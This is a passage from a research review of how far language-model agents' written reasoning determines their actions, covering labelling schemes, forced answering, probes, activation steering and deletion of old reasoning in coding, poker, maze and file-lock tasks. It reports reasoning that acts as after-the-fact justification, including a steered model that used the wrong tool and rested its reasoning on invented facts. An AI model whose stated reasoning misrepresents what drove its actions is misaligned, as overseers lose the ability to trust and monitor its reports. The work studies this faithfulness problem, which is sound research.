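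- Consistent: the agent makes the call it declared, or declares nothing and calls nothing.
- Tool mismatch: it declares one tool and calls another.
- Parameter mismatch: it calls the declared tool with different arguments.
- Omission: it never makes the declared call.
- Hallucinated action: it makes a call that it didn't declare and that nothing earlier in the conversation explains.

An omission resembles an empty change, and a hallucinated action is an extreme kind of silent change. The rules let an agent think several times, or make another call, before it does what it declared. This is sensible for the study's short customer-service conversations. In a bug fix that starts from a single request, the same rules might count an announcement at turn 14 as carried out even if the agent didn't open the cache file until turn 40.

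Zhao and colleagues looked for turning points for the worse by labelling 1,794 runs of coding agents, with more than 63,000 steps in total, from seven models in three harnesses. In each of the 1,184 failed runs, they marked three points: the decisive error (median about step 7), the point after which the agent never recovered (about step 12), and the first visible sign of trouble (about step 16). In one run, a command to change directory failed at step 2 without printing anything. The agent assumed it had worked, built a whole website in the wrong folder, and saw its first error message at step 23. A search for sentences beginning with "Wait" would have missed the most important turn in that run, because the agent didn't notice or announce any change.

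These labels depend on hindsight. When another model read only the first part of each run, it recognised at most 28.8% of the cases in which the agent was already past recovery. The labellers also made a causal judgement, by reading, about which error was "decisive", and they may sometimes have picked one that, if corrected, the agent would have made again a few steps later.

### Finding changes without the reasoning

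Nian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGraph*, detect changes of phase from actions and their results, without using the reasoning at all. They describe each step by a set of features, such as the tool, the type of command, the file and the kind of result, and pool the steps from many runs of the same task. The similarity of steps $i$ and $j$, with feature sets $K_i$ and $K_j$, is

$$\text{sim}(i,j) = \frac{\sum_{k \in K_i \cap K_j} \text{idf}(k)}{\sum_{k \in K_i \cup K_j} \text{idf}(k)}.$$

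The weight $\text{idf}(k)$ is larger for rarer features, so two steps that share an unusual error in the same file count as more alike than two steps that both read something. A program links two steps if each is among the other's six most similar steps, then finds tightly connected groups of steps. The agent may have changed phase where a run passes from one group to another through a single connecting step.

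Two annotators checked 100 of these crossings and judged that 82 involved at least a minor change of strategy or phase. The rate for randomly chosen consecutive steps was about 18%, or 4.6 times lower. The method therefore seems a good source of candidate turning points, including silent changes, although the check doesn't show how many changes it misses.

Nian and colleagues' method produced usable graphs for 146 of 150 tasks with the full set of features, but failed on most of the tasks when they kept only the action features. Needing the other features is a drawback for studying reasoning, because a new error message changes a step's features and could produce a crossing while the agent carries on as before. A labeller should check that the actions changed too before counting a crossing as a change of strategy.

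Turn 14 would probably get these labels:

| Scheme | Probable labels for turn 14 |
|---|---|
| Bouzenia and Pradel | The thought contradicts the previous one, and the action aligns with it |
| *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* | Recover in the reasoning, retrieve in the action |
| Yang and colleagues | Consistent |
| Zhao and colleagues | Recovery, if the work on the parser counts as an error |
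| Nian and colleagues | Possible crossing, because the agent moves to a new file |

Like Bouzenia and Pradel's labels, the others would all be the same if the sentence had had no effect.

### Using a model as the labeller

People can't label tens of thousands of turns, so most projects have a language model do part of the labelling. In Huang and colleagues' tool, the model answers exactly the same questions as the human labeller, which makes it easy to calculate kappa between them. When two models labelled the same six runs, they agreed on 91% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.82. That is encouraging, but there were only 22 answers, and one more disagreement would have reduced the agreement to 86%.

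Other results are less reassuring. Yang and colleagues had two models score the similarity of agents' behaviour from 1 to 5 on 50 comparisons. The models gave the same score 46% of the time and were within one point 94% of the time. The kappa of 0.70 gives partial credit for near misses. When one of the models scored the same material twice at its default setting, it gave the same score only 54% of the time. These tests concern the similarity scores, so they don't show how reliable the five labels for declared and actual tool calls are.

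Finding the exact step that matters is harder still. Li and colleagues asked three models from 2025 to identify the wrong steps in failed coding runs. The models' F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged steps that were wrong with the share of wrong steps that were flagged, were only 16% to 19%. The same models scored 46% to 48% with a system that first organised each run into a tree of steps that explored and steps that changed something. Current models would probably do better, but researchers should check this.

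To check the model's labels, the researcher has it label the sample that people have already labelled, calculates kappa for each label separately, and reads the disagreements before using the model on the rest. The sample should include turns that weren't used to write the model's instructions, or the check will overstate how well the model labels new turns. Agreement between two models can't replace this check, since both may make the same mistakes.

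### How a parser made poker agents look inconsistent

How a labeller extracts a decision from text can change the result completely. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, by Yufeng Wang, studies language models playing Texas Hold'em poker. In its consistency test, each agent reasoned, wrote its decision on a separate line, and then gave its action in a format the game program could read.

Wang used two programs to measure how often the stated decision differed from the action. One searched the free text for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call" and took the last match. The other read the decision line.

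| Model | Mismatch from phrases (responses it could read) | Mismatch from the decision line (responses it could read) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% (51%) | 0.7% (95%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% (76%) | 1.8% (100%) |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | not usable (under 1%) | 1.4% (62%) |

The phrase search failed because an agent weighing its options also mentions the ones it rejects. In a sentence like "I could call here, but raising is stronger", the program often picked the wrong action. The same method would report many changes that never happened if it were applied to a coding agent.

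The widths of Haiku's confidence intervals suggest that the first rate comes from about 200 decisions and the second from about 1,900, so the two rates were probably not measured on the same decisions. The comparison looks cleaner for Flash-Lite, where both rates seem to come from the same 441 decisions and the drop is nearly as large as Haiku's.

Even a mismatch rate below 1% is weak evidence that the reasoning mattered, because the agent only has to repeat a word it has just written. Checking whether the decision follows from the preceding reasoning is more informative.

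Wang had Haiku write four lines before each action: its estimated chance of winning, the pot odds, the rule and its decision. The pot odds are the cost of calling divided by the pot including that call. The rule was to fold if the chance of winning was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call. Haiku's decision matched a reference action in 62.1% of 1,928 complete answers. The reference action came from nearly the same rule, with the chance of winning estimated by simulation.

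Wang could analyse 653 of the remaining decisions. In 37.8% of them, Haiku's estimate of its chance of winning was off by more than 0.15. In 33.4%, the estimate was reasonable and the rule correct, but the decision didn't follow from them. The other 28.8% were borderline. In one case, Haiku estimated its chance of winning at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167, then restated the rule. The rule clearly required a raise, but Haiku called instead.

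Of the 218 decisions that broke the agent's own rule, 99.5% were too cautious, whereas mistakes in comparing numbers should have gone both ways. Wang attributes the excess caution to hedging phrases such as "marginal strength" overriding the rule. To test this, Wang told the agent to apply the rule mechanically and leave out such qualifications. The share of decisions that broke the rule fell from 13.9% to 6.8%, and almost all the remaining violations were too cautious.

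This is good evidence that Haiku could compare the numbers and often didn't act on the comparison. It is weaker evidence that the hedging words caused this, because the new instruction could have changed the wording and the decision independently. In the example above, the paper prints the sentence about marginal strength after the decision line, so that sentence cannot have caused the decision.

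The gap between reasoning and choice was also much less visible in DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model trained to reason before it answers. Broken rules accounted for 8.4% of its 466 analysable errors, and bad estimates for about half. Poker is an unusually convenient test because coding agents rarely state a numerical rule that someone can check, but labellers can still look for the same gap in a bug fix. If an agent spends thirteen sentences blaming the parser and then blames the cache in the last one, the last sentence will probably predict its action, and the earlier argument clearly didn't settle the choice.

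### When an error message explains both the sentence and the action

Suppose labellers have gone through 200 turns of coding runs (the numbers are invented). The agent announces a change of strategy at 50 of them and then changes strategy at 30 of those 50. It also changes strategy at 25 of the other 150 turns. The rates are 60% and 17%, which looks like strong evidence that announcements redirect the agent. The picture changes once the turns are split by whether an error message had just arrived:

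| Turns | Change of strategy after an announcement | Change of strategy without one |
|---|---|---|
| All | 30 of 50 (60%) | 25 of 150 (17%) |
| Error message just arrived | 28 of 40 (70%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| No error message | 2 of 10 (20%) | 11 of 130 (8%) |

After an error message, the agent changes strategy 70% of the time whether or not it announces anything. Only the turns without an error message show a difference. Averaging the differences in the two groups, weighted by group size, reduces the gap from 43 percentage points to 8. Most of the original gap arose because error messages tend to come before both announcements (40 of the 60 turns with an error message, against 10 of the 140 without) and changes of strategy (42 of 60, against 13 of 140). The error messages are a common cause that confounds the comparison, as at turn 13 of the bug fix.

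The remaining gap is based on ten turns. If announcements made no difference when there was no error message, we would still see two or more changes in those ten turns by chance about 23% of the time.

The table also doesn't show that announcements have no effect after an error message. With 40 turns in one group and 20 in the other, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 25 percentage points in each direction, and further if turns from the same run resemble each other. The 20 turns without an announcement may also contain reasoning that changed the action without any sentence a labeller would recognise as an announcement, so the table doesn't compare reasoning with no reasoning.

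Error messages are only one kind of new information, so a single yes-or-no label for them leaves out most of what an agent learns from its tools. Bouzenia and Pradel judged that only about 5% of actions by RepairAgent and OpenHands showed little or no influence from the latest result, compared with 26% for AutoCodeRover.

Runs also differ in how they respond to error signals. Zhao and colleagues found that these signals were visible in similar shares of successful and failed runs (74% and 72%), but 92% of the successful runs responded to at least one while recovery was still possible, compared with 37% of the failed ones. If responsive runs tend both to announce changes and to make them, and unresponsive runs tend to do neither, pooling them will produce a correlation between announcements and changes even among turns that follow an error. Comparing turns within the same run would help, but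 each further split leaves fewer turns in each group, and no split can account for what the model worked out without writing it down.

So labels can help select turns to rerun with the reasoning changed, but they can't alone show what caused the agent to change course. In the invented data, the two announced changes without an error message are the most interesting turns to rerun, because they have the fewest obvious competing explanations. The 20 empty changes and 25 silent ones are useful comparisons. A researcher should also pick some turns at random from those with no label of interest, since a turn like the failed directory command would otherwise never be tested. They should record what share of each kind of turn they chose, so that they can weight the results to represent whole runs.

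## Finding the point at which the next action is already settled

Labels can mark turn 14 of the bug fix as worth testing, but the reasoning in that turn may be long. The agent might write "Wait, the fault is in the cache, not the parser" in the fifteenth sentence, but it might have opened the cache file even if it had stopped writing after the twelfth. Researchers look for the point at which the action is settled by interrupting the reasoning and making the model act immediately, or by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the action from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

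### Forced answering

Forced answering grew out of the test in which Lanham and colleagues cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes the usual procedure:

1. Let the model finish its reasoning and record its answer.
2. Split the reasoning into steps, such as sentences.
3. Keep only the first $k$ steps, then add the marker that ends the reasoning and the opening words of an answer.
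4. Record what the model answers, and repeat for every $k$, including $k = 0$.

For an agent, the answer is its next action. If $x$ is the prompt, $r_1, \ldots, r_k$ are the steps kept and $s$ is the added text, the forced probability of action $a$ is

$$\pi_k(a) = \pi(a \mid x, r_1, \ldots, r_k, s).$$

The preferred action at each cut is the one with the highest probability. The commitment point is the earliest cut after which the preferred action never changes again. Suppose turn 14 has 16 sentences and forced answering gives these invented results:

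| Sentences kept | Edit the parser | Run the tests | Open the cache file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| 4 | 35% | 20% | 45% |
| 8 | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| 12 | 20% | 15% | 65% |
| 16 | 5% | 10% | 85% |

The agent prefers the cache at sentence 4, goes back to the parser at sentence 8 and settles on the cache at sentence 12, three sentences before it writes "Wait". *Drop the Act* (2026) defines commitment differently, as the first cut at which the forced answer is correct, and calls every later step performative. If opening the cache file is the correct action, the agent commits at sentence 4 under that definition, even though it would probably have edited the parser if interrupted at sentence 8.

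A coding agent needs repeated draws at each cut, so 20 cuts with 50 draws each would take 1,000 short continuations for a single turn. The added text must leave no room for more reasoning. When *OS-Pruner* (2026) ended the reasoning early but let models answer freely, two models with about 7 billion parameters kept reasoning in the answer, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gave only the answer.

### Probes

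A probe needs examples for which the outcome is known. The experimenter runs the model many times, labels each run with the action it took, and saves the activations from one place in the text, such as just before the first reasoning token. For a choice between calling a tool and not calling one, the probe is often a logistic regression, which turns the activations $h$ into a probability using one learned weight per number:

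$$p(\text{tool call}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w^\top h}}.$$

The experimenter then tests the probe on examples that were not used to train it. Researchers usually report the AUROC, which is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen run with a tool call above a randomly chosen run without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

A model's choice may already be settled even if a probe fails to predict it. *Reasoning Theater*, a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, tested whether probes could predict a model's final answer to four-option questions partway through its reasoning. Simple probes that used a single token's activations were at most 31.85% accurate, while probes that combined activations from all the tokens so far averaged 87.98%.

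A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason, for instance by identifying the task and predicting its usual outcome. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) shows how to guard against this in long runs. Its probes predict an agent's success or failure from activations after turns 1, 3, 5 and 10. The paper puts all runs of a given task in the same set, either training or test. It also compares the probes with a predictor that uses only the run's length so far, and checks the method with shuffled labels and random noise.

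### When an agent in a maze settles on its move

Okcu and colleagues used forced answering on gpt-oss-20b in their text maze, where the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They studied 1,276 decisions from 95 runs. They cut the reasoning for each decision at up to 80 points, usually 20 tokens apart, which gave 98,310 cuts.

Before the agent had written anything, the move it eventually made had an average probability of 0.34, not far above the 0.25 of a random guess. The average was 0.35 over the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 over the last quarter. The median commitment point came 49% of the way through the reasoning.

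In 753 decisions, the researchers could also identify a sentence in which the agent stated its final move and after which it mentioned no other. The agent's preference had settled before that sentence in all but one of these decisions, by a median of 523 tokens. But it settled before the agent first mentioned any candidate move in only 37% of decisions, so the agent had usually started discussing where to go by the time its preference settled.

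The preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, which is good evidence against a choice fixed from the start. Some of those changes were probably between nearly tied moves, because the probabilities were spread over several moves early in the reasoning. But an agent that had already chosen and was only writing a justification should show few changes of any kind. The changes did not reliably improve the choice. The researchers examined 682 of them more closely and found that 182 went from a worse move to one of the best available, while 161 went the other way.

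Okcu and colleagues describe the next action as settling gradually. The chance that the preferred move would change by the next cut fell from 13.3% in the first tenth of the reasoning to 1.9% in the last tenth. But these are averages over many decisions, and sudden changes at different points would also produce a smooth average.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found sudden changes within individual answers. They tested gpt-oss-20b and two other models on mathematics, logic and science questions. For gpt-oss-20b on one set of mathematics problems, the sentence that most raised the model's confidence typically had 4.6 times the effect of the next most important one. Across the question sets, that sentence came 43% to 68% of the way through the reasoning, which is close to the maze result despite the different definition. However, the researchers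 kept only questions that the model got wrong without reasoning and where reasoning substantially raised its confidence. The model therefore had to change its answer at some point, whereas the maze study included every decision.

### Easy questions, hard questions and backtracking

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's text reveals its answer as soon as the answer is available. They gave two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, two sets of multiple-choice questions, one mostly requiring recall and the other made up of graduate-level science problems. At each point in the reasoning, they predicted the final answer with a probe and with forced answering. They also had another language model read the text so far and say which answer, if any, it pointed to.

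On the recall questions, the probe and forced answering were accurate almost from the start, and the reader caught up later. On the science questions, all three began near chance and improved together. The researchers summarise this as the difference between the rates at which the probe's and the reader's accuracy rose, so zero means that both rose at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS-120B, the two values were closer together, at 0.435 and 0.227.

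In one of their examples, DeepSeek-R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant. It wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe gave one answer over 90% throughout. In another, the model was asked for the output of a line of Python code and first leaned towards the answer for Python 2. At step 38 it wrote that the question was about Python 3, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed to a different answer.

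The researchers also had a language model label steps where DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. There were 2.0 such steps per 100 in responses where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, and 4.5 per 100 in the others. Backtracking alone was rare in both groups, at 0.1 and 0.3 per 100. So a model that writes "Wait" is more likely to be uncertain, but the paper's claim that these moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large belief shifts seems too strong for a ratio of about two to one.

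The timing is even less clear. On the recall questions, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered about twice as often in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe's prediction as it did elsewhere, which could mean that the text was reporting a change that had already happened. This pattern did not hold on the science questions. For GPT-OSS-120B, the reconsideration tended to come before the shift. The results also changed substantially when the researchers used a different window or threshold for a large shift. They give little reason to assume either that the "Wait" at turn 14 caused the switch to the cache or that it merely reported it.

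### Tool decisions that a probe can predict before any reasoning

The strongest evidence for early decisions comes from the simple choice of whether to call a tool. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained probes on two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, using two sets of user requests. Only some of the requests matched an available tool. Just before the first reasoning token, the best probes predicted the model's choice with an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and request set, and above 0.95 in three.

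The prediction became less accurate about 5% of the way into the reasoning, then recovered to nearly 1 by the end. The probes' early and final predictions agreed on more than 80% of requests. In some of the remaining cases, the reasoning may have changed the decision. It is also unclear how much of the early signal reflects a decision. A probe that detected only whether an available tool matched the request, such as a weather tool for a question about the weather, would predict most of the model's choices.

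To test whether the signal affects behaviour, the researchers took the average activations before runs with a tool call and subtracted the average before runs without one. They then added this difference to the model's activations, or subtracted it from them, while the model was working, a technique called activation steering. Steering at the highest strength reversed 11% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the request set and the direction. Steering based on an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none.

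In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play a children's song, but the only available tool set the volume, so the model normally declined. With steering, it wrote that the request was about playing music, not changing the volume, but still used the tool to set the volume to 100. Two other language models, acting as judges, agreed on how to classify 58 cases from one request set in which steering had made Qwen3-4B call a tool. They classified the reasoning in 53 of these cases as relying on invented facts, default values or user intentions.

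This is worrying for anyone who treats reasoning as an explanation, but it doesn't show that the choice was settled before the reasoning, because the researchers applied the steering throughout the response. The steering could also have changed the decision by changing the reasoning. On the same request set, steering Qwen3-4B towards a tool call worked in 62% of cases with reasoning on and 29% with it off. This difference suggests that the reasoning had some influence, although reasoning also makes the response longer, which gives the steering more tokens to act on.

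In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) isolated the early state better. They gave Qwen3-8B pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb, such as "write" and "discuss", and measured the average difference in activations just before the first output token. They then added or removed that difference at that position only. In long customer-service conversations with 16 to 43 tools, removing it suppressed 36.7% of tool calls, and adding it produced a call in 70.0% of turns that would otherwise have had a text reply. A random change of the same size had almost no effect. The internal state therefore helps control whether the model calls a tool, but the model's reasoning was turned off, so the experiment doesn't show how often reasoning would have overridden that state.

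In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) also used probes, but to predict whether a model needs a tool rather than whether it will call one. They built a benchmark called When2Tool from 18 kinds of task, including arithmetic, factual questions and tracing code. They first made each model answer without tools, and labelled a tool as necessary if the model failed. The probes predicted this label from activations at the end of the prompt, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 across six models. Yet Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks, most of which it could have solved without tools, even though the probe could usually identify those tasks.

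### Why some choices settle earlier than others

A model can often recall a fact or match a request to a tool while reading the prompt, but it may need written steps to make a choice that depends on several intermediate results. The probe results in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) fit this explanation. Across five small models, the probes predicted the final answer before the model wrote any reasoning, with an AUROC of at least 0.988 when the task was to spot anachronisms. On logical deduction, where reasoning improved the answers most, their AUROC was only 0.69 to 0.88.

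The maze shows similar differences within one task. In the quarter of decisions with the shortest reasoning, the median commitment point came 0.32 of the way through the reasoning, compared with 0.60 in the quarter with the longest. The agent also started with a bias towards moving right. When it moved right, that move had an average probability of 0.66 before any reasoning, and the median commitment point was 0.39. When it moved down, the figures were 0.14 and 0.61. Reasoning apparently contributed more when the final move was not the one the agent initially favoured.

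The model matters too, perhaps more than the difficulty of the question. Scalena and colleagues found that on the question sets where gpt-oss-20b settled 43% to 68% of the way through, Google's Gemma 4 often settled after 13% to 23%. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared types of model on multiple-choice questions about common sense, logic and science. Models that had learned to reason by imitating a stronger model's output changed their initial answer 65% of the time, compared with 24% for models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, and 25% for ordinary chat models.

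A single turn of a coding task may contain several choices that settle at different times. The agent is almost certain from the start to call some tool, since that is how it works. Which file it opens may depend on the reasoning, unless the last error message names the file. If it edits the cache code, it may choose the file early and work out the change much later. A probe that predicts "tool call" before the reasoning begins doesn't show when the agent settles the other two choices, so the experimenter should measure commitment separately for each action class of interest.

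### Is everything after the commitment point decorative?

The commitment point can be identified only in hindsight, which is one reason not to conclude that the second half of the maze agent's reasoning had no effect. By Okcu and colleagues' definition, stopping there always gives the same preferred action as the full reasoning, but nobody watching the agent could have known that the preference would not change again. In 8.9% of cases where the eventual move already had a probability above 0.9, the agent later preferred a different move at least once before returning to it. That figure leaves out cases where the agent was equally confident in a move it finally abandoned, so it probably understates how often strong preferences change.

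A fairer test uses only the information available at the time to decide when to stop the reasoning. When Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 once their probe was 95% confident, they saved 68% of the tokens on recall questions and kept 97% of the original accuracy. Scalena and colleagues stopped gpt-oss-20b on mathematics problems as soon as a probe indicated that the answer was final. This saved 39% of the tokens but kept only 89% of the accuracy. Waiting for five consecutive indications saved 26% of the tokens and kept 98% of the accuracy. Much of the later text seemed unnecessary for the answer, especially on easy questions. However, accuracy can hide changes in individual answers, because newly correct answers cancel out newly wrong ones.

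The preferred action can also stay the same while its probability changes. In the bug fix, the agent settles on the cache at sentence 12 with a probability of 65%, and the last four sentences raise that probability to 85%. Over 100 runs, those sentences would lead to about 20 more visits to the cache file, so they are functional deliberation even though they come after the commitment point. Similarly, in the maze, the median commitment point was 0.49, but the probability of the eventual move did not stay above 0.8 until a median of 0.65.

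Forced answers may also differ from natural ones. The added text pushes the model to choose when it might otherwise have stayed undecided, and the model rarely meets such an interruption in ordinary use. At the last cut in the maze, the forced move matched the actual move in every decision, which suggests that forcing doesn't change the answer at the end of the reasoning. Cuts in the middle of the reasoning have no natural action to compare with. Letting the agent continue from the same cut would show what it does without the interruption, which may differ from the forced answer.

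Probes have a different weakness, since a model may not use the information that a probe finds. Okcu and colleagues used the activations of the maze agent's last 12 reasoning tokens to predict how decided it was, with a correlation of 0.77. But when they adjusted those activations to favour a particular move, the agent switched to it in only 3.6% of cases, no more often than after a random adjustment. Swapping in written reasoning from another decision had a much larger effect. The test is imperfect because the probe predicted how decided the agent was rather than which move it preferred, and other adjustments might have worked. Still, this result and the extra calls in When2Tool are good reasons not to treat a successful probe as proof of what caused an action.

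Later text may also check the choice. In the maze, words related to checking were 3.7 times as frequent after the commitment point as before it. A check that finds no problem leaves the action unchanged, but it could have changed it if it had found one. Suppose the agent has decided to delete a file and then rereads the user's instructions. The rereading prevents a serious mistake in runs where deletion isn't allowed. In runs where it is allowed, the rereading has no visible effect, so forced answering would make it look as if it served no purpose.

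Scalena and colleagues tested something close to this by changing numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on hard mathematics problems. When they altered 20% of the numbers after the commitment point, the model kept its answer 95% of the time, compared with 61% when they altered numbers before it. With half the numbers altered, the figures were 72% and 27%. So the later text mattered much less but still affected the answer. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the model still had intact earlier reasoning when the later numbers were altered, but had no later reasoning to correct the altered earlier numbers.

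Settling early may sometimes be a sign of poor reasoning. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026), confidence was typically high early when a model took a shortcut and rose more gradually when it worked through the problem. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports flaws in 37.3% of prematurely confident responses to an arithmetic puzzle and in two of the other 17 (11.8%), which is a small sample. Detecting that an agent settled early might therefore be useful for monitoring, even if the text that followed had no effect on the action.

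Finally, each of these experiments measures a single answer or action. The maze agent received only the current state of the maze at each step, so it could not later reread anything it wrote after the commitment point. But if a coding agent's old reasoning stays in the prompt, a remark it adds after settling on the cache at turn 14 could still affect what it does at turn 31.

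## Deleting reasoning from the current turn and from the history

At turn 31 of the bug fix, a test failure points back to the parser. An experimenter could turn off the agent's reasoning for that turn, so that it has to act right after reading the failure, with the cache sentence from turn 14 still in its prompt. This tests whether the agent needs to work something out at turn 31. Alternatively, the experimenter could delete the old sentence and let the agent reason as usual, which tests whether it needs its earlier notes. In the file-locking experiment by Mouseli and Moayedi, turning reasoning off had about forty times the effect of deleting old reasoning, though people might describe either as "removing the reasoning".

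### The file-lock task

The task takes place in a small file system with three log files and a file called report.txt. Each file is in one of two folders, /logs or /archive, and is either locked or unlocked. The agent has to move every unlocked log file to /archive, never touch a locked file, and leave report.txt locked at the end. It gives one command per turn, for up to eight turns. It can list a folder, check whether a file is locked, and lock, unlock, move, or delete a file.

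The first message gives the lock status of every file. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job flips the lock status of a random file, and the agent learns which file changed but not its new status. If beta.log starts locked, one flip unlocks it and a second locks it again. All commands and results stay in the prompt in every condition, so the agent can always work out which files are locked, no matter which reasoning the experimenters delete.

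The agent either reasons before each command or writes only the command. From its earlier turns, the prompt keeps the commands alone, the commands and visible replies, or everything, including the private reasoning. Let $V$ be the violation rate, the share of the agent's attempts to move or delete a file in /logs that target a locked one. The effect of generating reasoning at the current turn is

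$$\Delta_{\text{gen}} = V(\text{no reasoning, commands kept}) - V(\text{reasoning, commands kept}),$$

and the effect of retaining old reasoning is

$$\Delta_{\text{ret}} = V(\text{reasoning, commands kept}) - V(\text{reasoning, everything kept}).$$

Qwen3-8B had these violation rates in the standard episodes and in longer ones with sixteen turns and seven switches:

| Reasons at the current turn | Kept from earlier turns | Eight turns | Sixteen turns |
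|---|---|---|---|
| No | Commands | 22.8% | 28.5% |
| Yes | Commands | 1.9% | 4.6% |
| Yes | Commands and visible replies | 2.3% | 4.8% |
| Yes | Everything | 1.4% | 1.7% |

In the eight-turn episodes, $\Delta_{\text{gen}}$ was 20.9 percentage points and $\Delta_{\text{ret}}$ was 0.5. In the longer episodes, $\Delta_{\text{gen}}$ was 24.0 and $\Delta_{\text{ret}}$ was 2.8, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.6 to 5.1. Deleting the old reasoning more than doubled the violation rate in the longer episodes, even though the agent wrote new reasoning at every turn. Mouseli and Moayedi did not establish which feature of the longer episodes made old reasoning more useful, and the bug fix is nearly four times as long as those episodes.

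Old reasoning also has effects that the violation rate doesn't measure. For Qwen3.5-9B, keeping all reasoning reduced the violation rate only from 4.8% to 3.4% but raised the share of successful episodes from 53% to 65%. Most of that gain seems to have come from the agent leaving report.txt locked at the end more often.

Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B committed 112 violations on log files, and 106 of them involved files that the history explicitly described as locked and that nothing had switched since. The agent therefore rarely failed because it lost track of the switches. Current reasoning seems to help it apply the rule to facts it already has, as well as work out new ones.

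### When an old note goes out of date

Old reasoning helped more when the agent could not reason at the current turn, but it also caused errors. Mouseli and Moayedi found 150 points per model at which an earlier visible reply had correctly stated a log file's lock and nothing had affected that lock since. They continued each history twice, once without any announcement of a change and once with a latest message announcing that the background job had just switched the file, which made the earlier reply wrong.

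They measured how well the agent responded with what they call update sensitivity:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,(m_i^{\text{update}} - m_i^{\text{no update}}).$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 if the agent moves the file and 0 if it doesn't. The sign $s_i$ is $+1$ if the switch unlocks the file and $-1$ if it locks it, so a positive value means the agent's moves changed in the right direction.

With the visible notes in the prompt but no current reasoning, Qwen3-8B had an update sensitivity of 0.07, compared with 0.33 with current reasoning. For Qwen3.5-9B, the figures were 0.11 and 0.31. In the 75 cases where the switch had just locked a file, Qwen3-8B without reasoning still moved the file 31 times, compared with 36 times when there was no switch. The outdated notes made this mistake more common, since Qwen3-8B made it only 10 times when the prompt contained no notes.

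Even with reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 21 of the 75 cases. In all 21, the job had switched the same file earlier in the episode, and the agent wrongly concluded in its reasoning that the file was unlocked. The experimenters then reran the task with and without labels showing which command each announcement followed. The agent made 26 of these errors without the labels and 13 with them. The labels made the events easier to tell apart, but they had no clear effect when the agent didn't reason. This is good evidence that the agent used its reasoning to combine the events.

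These results come from single decisions, and the experimenters inserted most of the announcements themselves. Still, the cache sentence could cause the same trouble at turn 31. If the agent has fixed the cache by then but a real parser bug remains, it is more likely to notice the bug by reasoning about the new failure than by acting on its old note.

### Deleting old reasoning in long practical tasks

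The file-lock agent has to keep track of only four files. In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) deleted old reasoning from an agent doing more realistic work. DeepSeek V4 Flash attempted 260 coding, office, security and web tasks from the WorkBuddyBench benchmark, with reasoning on throughout. After each step, a smaller model estimated how predictable each paragraph of the agent's reasoning was. The harness then replaced the most predictable 80% of paragraphs with a skip marker and left the actions and tool results unchanged.

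With pruning, the average reward rose from 0.699 to 0.718, while input tokens fell by 25.5% and output tokens by 14.4%. But the whole gain came from the 60 security tasks, where the reward rose from 0.478 to 0.707. On the other 200 tasks, it fell from 0.765 to 0.721. The agent did better with pruning on 102 tasks and worse on 82, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 16% of the time. The results show that an agent can lose much of its old reasoning without a large drop in performance, but they are weak evidence that pruning improves its work.

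Wang and colleagues compared more kinds of deletion on a fixed set of 80 tasks, 20 of each type:

| Deleted after each step | Average reward | Change in total tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.627 | |
| Random 5% of reasoning tokens | 0.680 | −53.5% |
| Random 10% | 0.676 | −60.3% |
| Random 20% | 0.676 | −43.8% |
| Random 40% | 0.676 | −51.0% |
| Most predictable 80% of paragraphs | 0.738 | −17.0% |
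| All reasoning | 0.718 | −62.9% |

Deleting all the old reasoning raised the reward and cut token use by almost two thirds. Deleting a random 5% of the reasoning tokens raised the security score from 0.442 to 0.642, so the gain probably didn't depend much on what the deleted text said. Either almost any change to the history helps on these tasks, or the unchanged agent had an unusually bad run.

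The token savings are also only weakly related to the amount of text deleted. The selective method saved the least, perhaps partly because it stopped pruning whenever the history was too long for the smaller model to read (over 42,000 tokens). Wang and colleagues use the term "trajectory amplification" for the general pattern, in which a small deletion changes an action, which changes the next observation, and so on until the agent is on a different course. A difference in the number of turns has a magnified effect on token use because the harness sends the whole history with every request. If the history grows steadily, a run with half as many turns uses only about a quarter of the input tokens.

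They also prove a limit on how far the runs can diverge. If a deletion shifts the distribution of the next action by a total variation distance of at most $\epsilon$ at each of $K$ turns, then the distributions of whole runs differ by at most

$$1 - (1-\epsilon)^K.$$

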